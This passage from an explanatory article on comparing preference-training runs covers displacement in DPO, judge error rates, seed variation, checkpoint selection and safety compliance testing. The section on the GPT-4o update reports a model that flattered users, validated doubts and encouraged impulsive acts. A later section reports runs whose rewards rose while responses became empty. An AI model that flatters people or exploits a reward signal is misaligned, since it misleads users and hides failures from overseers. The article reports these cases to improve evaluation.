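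Pairs of refusals work in much the same way. For more than 70% of the prompts, both models refused. Subtracting one refusal from the other removes much of what they share, which is the part the developer cares about. The remaining difference may be in wording or firmness, and it can point toward compliance.

#### Finding the harmful pairs

To predict which pairs cause displacement, Razin and colleagues derived a similarity measure called the centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H^+$ be the sum of the model's internal states over the tokens of the preferred response, and $H^-$ the same sum for the rejected one. Then

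$$\text{CHES}=H^+\cdot H^- - \lVert H^+\rVert^2.$$

A high CHES score means the model represents the two responses in a preference pair similarly. One test of the measure sorted a general preference dataset by CHES score and trained models on groups of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in groups with higher scores. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other didn't predict how much probability was lost.

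Their remedy is to remove pairs with high scores, after adjusting for length. When they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest scores, refusals became more common instead of rarer. Adding a loss term that directly raises the probability of preferred responses also prevented the drop, but increased refusals less. Filtering discards a lot of data, since the refusal rate dropped again when they kept more than about 15% of the pairs. A human-labelled dataset of responses from many different models caused no displacement, so collecting clearly different responses may be better where a developer can afford it.

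#### Later evidence

Later work has reproduced the fall in probability on other kinds of data. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) reports it for Llama 3 8B on summaries and for a small Qwen model on general instructions. In the Qwen run, all ten preferred responses examined became steadily less likely over four passes through the data. A modified loss reduced the problem but somewhat lowered accuracy on science and mathematics questions. Neither experiment measured refusals. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) cites several studies in which DPO made models worse at mathematics and reasoning. Displacement is a plausible cause because most problems have few correct answers, so lost probability is likely to go to a wrong one.

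Training on pairs of clearly different responses doesn't guarantee success either. *Manacá-1B-Instruct-2* (Menezes, Cardoso and Porto, 2026) describes an attempt to teach a 1.7-billion-parameter Portuguese model to refuse harmful requests. Each pair contrasted a good refusal with the model's own harmful answer. After 153 steps of DPO with $\beta=0.1$, the logged preferred reward was 0.85, the margin was 1.03 and the accuracy was nearly 100%, but the model refused none of 16 held-out harmful requests.

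A reward of 0.85 at that coefficient means that a typical preferred refusal had become about 4,900 times as probable, so this wasn't displacement. The refusal must have started out so improbable that the increase made no practical difference. The 2025 study of implicit rewards by Razin, Lin and colleagues had shown that this could happen. Menezes and colleagues explain that the margin compares two complete responses, while the model's behaviour depends on the first token it picks when writing freely. With only 16 requests, the true refusal rate could have been as high as 17%, but a developer reading a log like this one would expect a much higher rate. Menezes and colleagues trained the next version directly on examples of refusals instead, and it refused 97.2% of 218 harmful requests.

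### Similar scores with different losses of safety

Runs can also have almost the same training scores but differ greatly in how much safety they lose. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Similar Models Learn Differently*, made two versions of a 1-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. One version was trained on ordinary web text and the other on text about harmful requests and how to criticize unsafe answers. After identical instruction tuning, they refused 89.5% and 88.2% of harmful requests. The researchers then gave both versions the same further training, either DPO on general preferences or GRPO on finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers.

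| Training | Measure | Web text | Safety text |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Accuracy on held-out preference pairs | 49.3% | 50.0% |
| DPO | Fall in refusal rate, in percentage points | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| GRPO | Accuracy on the arithmetic task | 59.4% | 58.7% |
| GRPO | Fall in refusal rate, in percentage points | 16.9 | 6.1 |

The figures are averages over three seeds. Judged by accuracy alone, each pair of runs would look equivalent. As with bias substitution, the score didn't measure what was damaged. The reward in the GRPO runs scored the arithmetic without error, so a more accurate scorer wouldn't have helped.

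Lu and colleagues branched off from a model trained on only 49 billion tokens. When they repeated the DPO experiment on one trained on 4 trillion, the difference between the versions shrank to about half a point. The version trained on safety text also refused more harmless requests, so it hadn't simply become better at detecting harmful ones. The main results relied on a search for phrases such as "I cannot", but a trained classifier found a similar gap on the same responses (8.2 points, compared with 9.3 for the phrase search).

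### Judges that make different mistakes on different models

Counting harmful responses avoids relying on a training score, but the judge that does the counting also makes mistakes. Suppose a share $a$ of a model's responses are harmful. The judge flags harmful responses at its true positive rate (TPR) and harmless ones at its false positive rate (FPR). Correct flags make up $\text{TPR}\times a$ of all responses and false alarms make up $\text{FPR}\times(1-a)$, so

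$$\text{expected measured rate}=\text{TPR}\times a+\text{FPR}\times(1-a).$$

Chouldechova and colleagues use this formula to construct an example in which two equally safe systems appear to differ in safety. They also found the comparison of one response with 392.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| True harmful rate | 50% | 50% |
| True positive rate | 76% | 90% |
| False positive rate | 16% | 30% |
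| Judge's overall accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Expected measured rate | 46% | 60% |

The judge is equally accurate on both systems, but it misses more harm from system A and raises more false alarms about system B. More responses would only make the false difference look more certain. If a developer has enough human labels to estimate both error rates for each system, solving the formula for $a$ removes the bias:

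$$a=\frac{\text{measured rate}-\text{FPR}}{\text{TPR}-\text{FPR}}.$$

This gives (0.46 − 0.16)/0.6 = 0.5 for system A and (0.60 − 0.30)/0.6 = 0.5 for system B.

When the judge has the same error rates on two models, it ranks them correctly on average as long as its TPR is higher than its FPR, but it understates the difference between them. With system A's error rates, a fall in the true harmful rate from 2% to 1% would appear as a fall from 17.2% to 16.6%. A test with 1,000 responses per model couldn't reliably detect this halving.

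The numbers for systems A and B are invented, but judges do make more errors on some systems than on others. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe behaviour in Claude 2.1 for harm but rarely made that mistake with other models. They also cite a finding that measured attack success falls as responses get longer, and suggest that the judge's error rates may depend on length. If so, the same judge's error rates could change between checkpoints in a training run, because preference training often makes responses longer.

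False alarms matter most when real failures are rare. In the tests of the final Manacá model, a phrase search failed to recognize 6 of 218 responses as refusals, which suggested a harmful rate of up to 2.8%. Menezes and colleagues read only those six and found one real failure, a rate of 0.46%. The true rate would be higher if the search had mistaken any harmful answers for refusals.

They also found that a judge may not return a verdict. On a conversation benchmark with six safety prompts, their judge, a Claude model, declined to score two of the prompts whatever the response said. The reported average therefore covered only four prompts, without any notice of the change, as it had in eight earlier sets of results. Models in the same test were still comparable because the judge dropped the same two prompts for all of them, but a comparison with another judge's results would be between averages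 over different sets of prompts.

Attack success rates can mislead even with a perfect judge if the prompts aren't harmful. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published study that reported attack success rates above 80% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in a category called "political activities". They found that answering only one of the category's ten prompts would clearly break OpenAI's rules. Seven were borderline and two were harmless. A model that answers the harmless prompts looks less safe than one that refuses everything.

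### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT, that made it much more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed review. Tests on fixed datasets generally looked good, and the small share of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. It released the update because of the favourable numbers, despite the testers' doubts, and later called this the wrong decision.

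This case is stronger evidence than an experiment in one respect, because a company acted on the scores and released the model to the public. But it's a poor example of incomparable scales, because the trial compared two models on the same measures. As far as anyone outside OpenAI can tell, it correctly showed which one users liked more. Users can like a model that flatters them, so calibrating the scores or converting their units would not have made them a measure of sycophancy.

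Reward scales may have contributed to the problem earlier, during training. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. When a developer adds rewards together, their units determine how much each one counts. Suppose flattery lowers the main reward by 1 point and raises the user-feedback reward by 0.3. The sum discourages flattery. If the user-feedback reward used units a fifth as large, the same preference would add 1.5 points, and the sum would encourage flattery. OpenAI hasn't published the weights or the units, so it isn't known whether this happened.

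### Warnings in system cards

Developers publish safety results for new models in documents called model cards or system cards, and readers naturally compare one release with the next. Google's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, from February 2026, warns that its results are "not directly comparable" with those in earlier Gemini cards. Google says it has refined its automated evaluations to reduce false positives and negatives and has updated its sets of prompts.

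Such a refinement can halve the measured rate of harmful responses, according to the formula for judge error. Suppose 5% of a model's responses are harmful and the judge has system A's error rates. The measured rate is then 19%. If the developer lowers the judge's false positive rate from 16% to 6%, the measured rate falls to 9.5%. The model would seem twice as safe on the second card, even though it hadn't changed. The warning matters more because the differences in Google's safety table are small, such as −0.33% for safety with images and +0.11% for safety across languages.

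A developer can avoid the problem by retesting the old model with the new evaluation. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic says that it updated its safety tests for longer conversations and that the new model's overall performance is comparable to that of Claude Sonnet 4.6. Its July card for Claude Opus 5 ranks that model above three others on an automated audit of behaviour, and reports that it cooperated with misuse less than any other model tested in that audit. These comparisons are sound if every model was given the same version of the tests and scored by the same judge. If the older models' scores were taken from their original cards, the comparisons would have the same weakness as the HELM toxicity ranking.

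## How should two runs be compared in practice?

Suppose a developer has trained two policies, run A and run B, from the same reference policy and wants to know which is better. As in the opening example, their logged mean rewards are 2.1 and 5.4, from two different reward models. The developer also has an earlier checkpoint of run B and a frozen reward model that neither run trained against. All three policies answer the same 600 prompts with the same decoding settings, and the frozen model scores the responses.

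| | Run A | Run B, final | Run B, earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score from the frozen model | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.22 |
| KL divergence from the reference (nats) | 8 | 21 | 8 |

### From the logs to a common scorer

The reward models' random seeds could have produced the logged gap of 3.3 points, so the gap is not evidence of a difference between the policies. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2024) trained reward models for summarization with four seeds at each of three sizes. For the 2.8-billion-parameter models, the standard deviation between seeds was 2.4 points for the mean validation score but only 0.3 percentage points for accuracy. The gap between two such models' mean scores would have a standard deviation of about 3.4 points.

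Run B's final checkpoint leads by 0.08 on the frozen model's scores. Those scores have their own units, so the drop in the lead from 3.3 to 0.08 isn't informative by itself. It's more useful to compare the lead with the standard deviation of scores across prompts. If that is 2 points for each policy, the lead is 4% of it.

Run B has also diverged much further from the reference policy, so even a real lead might only reflect a weaker KL penalty or longer training. When the runs are compared at a divergence of 8 nats, run A leads by 0.08. If both gaps are real, run B's final score is higher because it diverged further, and run A's method gets more reward at the same divergence. A developer who only wants to release the better model should compare the two release candidates, whatever their divergences.

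### Paired differences and the bootstrap

To find out whether a gap of 0.08 could be chance, the developer should subtract the two scores on each prompt and study the 600 differences. The subtraction removes the reward model's arbitrary shift on each prompt, along with anything else that raises or lowers both scores together. The variance of a difference is

$$\mathrm{Var}(s_A-s_B)=\mathrm{Var}(s_A)+\mathrm{Var}(s_B)-2\,\mathrm{Cov}(s_A,s_B).$$

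If the two policies' scores have a correlation of 0.8 across prompts, the differences have a standard deviation of 1.26. Dividing by $\sqrt{600}$ gives a standard error of 0.052 for the average difference, and a 95% interval of −0.02 to 0.18. Treating the scores as two unrelated samples would give an interval of −0.15 to 0.31, more than twice as wide. If the correlation is the same for both gaps, the paired interval applies to each. It includes zero, so neither lead is established.

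The bootstrap gives a similar interval without assuming a normal distribution. The developer draws 600 prompts at random from the original 600, allowing repeats, and averages their differences. After 10,000 such draws, the interval spans the middle 95% of the averages. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) also resamples paired items when comparing models. If each prompt has ten responses, they should stay together in each draw, because responses to the same prompt are not independent.

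The developer then has a model judge compare run A directly with run B's earlier checkpoint, showing the responses in random order. Run A wins on 318 of the 600 prompts, or 53%. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.53\times0.47/600}$, about 2 percentage points, so the 95% interval is 49% to 57%. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026), a preregistered study of model judges, calls a result significant only if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from 50%. Run A's win rate is 1.5 standard errors from 50%, so it is not significant by that threshold.

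The interval includes both a slight loss and a 57% win rate, so it doesn't show that the models are equally good either. If the true win rate is 53%, the developer needs about 2,200 prompts for an 80% chance of a significant result.

The interval also leaves out the judge's systematic errors. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports that 14% of pairwise verdicts changed when the researchers reran the judge, and 25% of majority outcomes changed when they reworded its instructions but kept the meaning. The spread across prompts already includes random changes of verdict. But as with systems A and B earlier, a judge whose error rates differ between the models could produce a 53% win rate when the two are equally good.

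People can label a sample of pairs to measure these error rates. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives an interval that includes the uncertainty from both the test prompts and the labelled sample. The sample should cover both models, because the judge's error rates can differ between them. In one of Fiedler's tests, on biology questions, the judge was much better at telling right answers from wrong ones for one model than for the other. A correction that used the same error rates for both favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

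### Variation between seeds

A developer can resample prompts to test whether one finished model is better than another. To claim that run A's training method is better, the developer also has to know how much the result would change with another training seed.

In preference training, changing the seed can easily shift the win rate by more than 3 points. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) trained small models with online DPO, which collects new preference pairs from the current policy, using three seeds per setting. In its harmlessness experiments with the two stronger judges, the standard deviation of the win rate across seeds was 1 to 5 percentage points. With a weak judge, it reached 39 points in one setting.

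*Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares SimPO with a new method, GAPO, on a 7-billion-parameter model. Over three seeds, SimPO's length-controlled win rates were 30.4%, 30.9% and 33.0%, and GAPO's were 33.9%, 34.3% and 35.3%. If the methods were equally good, all three GAPO runs would beat all three SimPO runs one time in 20. The paper reports the seed used during development separately, which is sensible because choices made during development may suit that seed.

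How much the seed matters varies between experiments. In *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026), DPO raised one score by an average of 0.089 over five seeds, and the gain had a standard deviation of only 0.010. But in *Why2Speak* (2026), which used reinforcement learning, results varied more between seeds than between the two reward functions. An overall average can also hide variation. *CaveBench* (2026) reports two KTO runs that differed by 2.5 points overall (47.8% and 50.3%) but by 6.5 points on one group of questions (35.0% and 41.5%).

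Some apparent variation between seeds comes from the evaluation itself. *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* (2026) examined which problems different training runs labelled as too hard to learn. Sampling new answers from a single checkpoint reproduced about 81% of the disagreement between seeds. A developer should therefore evaluate one checkpoint twice before attributing a difference between runs to training.

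Suppose the developer trains each method with two more seeds and scores every run at 8 nats. Run A's method gets 1.30, 1.19 and 1.36, and run B's gets 1.22, 1.31 and 1.27. The averages are 1.28 and 1.27, and the 95% interval for the difference is −0.14 to 0.17. Three seeds are too few to detect a gap of 0.08. Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026), in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, give a formula for the number needed per method:

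$$n\approx 2\left(\frac{(1.96+1.28)\,\sigma}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between seeds and $\Delta$ is the true difference. This gives a 90% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% level. With $\sigma=0.07$ and $\Delta=0.08$, it gives about 16 seeds per method. Few developers can afford that, so they should either look for larger differences or limit their claims to the models they have. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for measurements such as speed, but not for a two-point gain in accuracy from reinforcement learning.

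### The best of many checkpoints

The highest-scoring checkpoint's score usually overstates how good it is, because chance helped it come out on top. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, measured this effect in 75 training runs by splitting the test questions in half. The checkpoint with the highest accuracy on one half beat the final checkpoint by 1.33 percentage points on that half, but by only 0.05 on the other. These models were trained to imitate example answers rather than to learn from preferences, but the same problem arises whenever a developer picks the best of several noisy scores.

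*The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) gives a formula for the average overstatement when one picks the best of $K$ candidates:

$$(1-h^2)\,\sigma\,\kappa_K.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the candidates' measured scores, $h^2$ is the share of their variance that reflects real differences, and $\kappa_K$ is the expected maximum of $K$ standard normal draws, about 1.87 for $K = 20$. If 20 checkpoints have scores with a standard deviation of 0.06 and half the variance is noise, the highest-scoring checkpoint's score is about 0.06 too high.

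Estimating this bias from the standard error of a single checkpoint's score would usually overstate it, because an easy set of prompts raises every checkpoint's score together. In *Winning by Peeking* (2026), a bound that ignored these shared errors was 1.30 points, while the actual bias was 0.27.

In the comparison at 8 nats, the developer picked run B's checkpoint by its divergence, so a lucky score did not influence the choice. But if run A's checkpoint was the highest-scoring of 20, luck could account for most of its 0.08 lead. Choosing checkpoints on one set of prompts and comparing them on another fixes this problem. *PragReST* (2026) follows a fixed rule of this kind, picking the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on newly generated questions that are separate from its test benchmarks.

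### A second scorer and a direct measure of safety

A scorer used in training can miss a complete failure. In one of Oh and colleagues' runs, the policy's responses became shorter until all 16 sampled responses were empty. By then, the reward model that had guided training preferred the policy to its starting model more than 70% of the time. Two of Huang and colleagues' 1-billion-parameter PPO runs had a similar problem. They drifted about 50 and 85 nats from the reference and had higher rewards, but GPT-3.5 preferred their summaries to human-written ones less than 20% of the time.

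The frozen model in the example avoids the most direct form of this problem, but it may make some of the same mistakes as the training reward models. The developer should add another scorer with a different base model and different training data, and read a sample of the responses. Suppose this scorer puts run B's earlier checkpoint ahead by 0.03 points on its own scale, with an interval of −0.05 to 0.11. The two scorers rank the two policies differently, but neither lead is large enough to rule out chance.

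None of these scores measures safety directly. To measure it, the developer gives 500 harmful requests to run A and to run B's earlier checkpoint. People who don't know which model wrote each response judge whether it complies with the request, and the developer counts how often each model complied.

| | Requests |
|---|---|
| Both complied | 5 |
| Only run A complied | 4 |
| Only run B's checkpoint complied | 11 |
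| Neither complied | 480 |

Run A complied with 1.8% of the requests and run B's checkpoint with 3.2%. Only the 15 requests on which they differed help determine which is safer. Run A complied with 4 of these and run B's checkpoint with 11. If each model were equally likely to be the one that complied, a split at least this uneven would occur 12% of the time. The 95% interval for the difference in compliance rates is −0.1 to 2.9 percentage points.

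A compliance rate, unlike a reward, has a true zero, so the developer can compare it with a limit set before the test. Run A's 95% interval is about 1% to 3.4%, so the test can't show that run A would meet a limit of 2%.

Compliance rates also vary between training seeds. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, fine-tuned a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on ordinary instructions with five seeds. In the most extreme case, the share of unsafe requests it fulfilled ranged from 73% to 82% across seeds. *Safety for Whom?* (2026) found that two seeds differed by up to 2.3 percentage points in unsafe responses to harmful requests and by up to 8 points in refusals of harmless ones. The developer should count unnecessary refusals too, since a model that refuses everything also has a low compliance rate. *SafeEvo* (2026) trains four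 seeds per method and resamples 159 paired prompts to account for variation in both seeds and prompts.

The data therefore don't establish that either policy is better or safer. If the developer can run only one more test, trying a larger number of harmful requests would be a good choice. With 1,500 requests and the same proportions, the interval for the difference would be 0.5 to 2.3 percentage points, which would favour run A. The developer should fix the number of requests in advance, because stopping as soon as a result looks significant produces too many false positives.

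### What to save

Small technical details can make it impossible to reproduce an old score. In Interconnects' *A case study in reproducibility of evaluation with RewardBench*, one reward model gave five identical copies of a text in the same batch scores between −1.98 and −2.74. Using the wrong chat template (the template marks where each speaker's turn begins) lowered another model's mean score for preferred responses from 3.61 to about 2.7. That drop is more than ten times the gap between run A and run B.

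To rescore old runs later, a developer should save:

- **Outputs:** the full text of every response, with its raw score, checkpoint and training seed.
- **Scorer version:** the weights if possible, or the exact version and date of a hosted model, along with the judge's instructions, chat template, numerical precision, batch size, and padding and truncation settings.
- **Prompts:** the exact text, including any system prompt, and which prompts the developer used to choose checkpoints.
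- **Decoding settings:** temperature, number of samples, length limit and sampling seed.
- **Reference model:** the weights, and every replacement if the run reset its reference.
- **Beta:** its value throughout the run, and whether the code subtracted the KL penalty before or after rescaling the rewards.
- **Normalization statistics:** the mean, standard deviation and clipping limits at each step.
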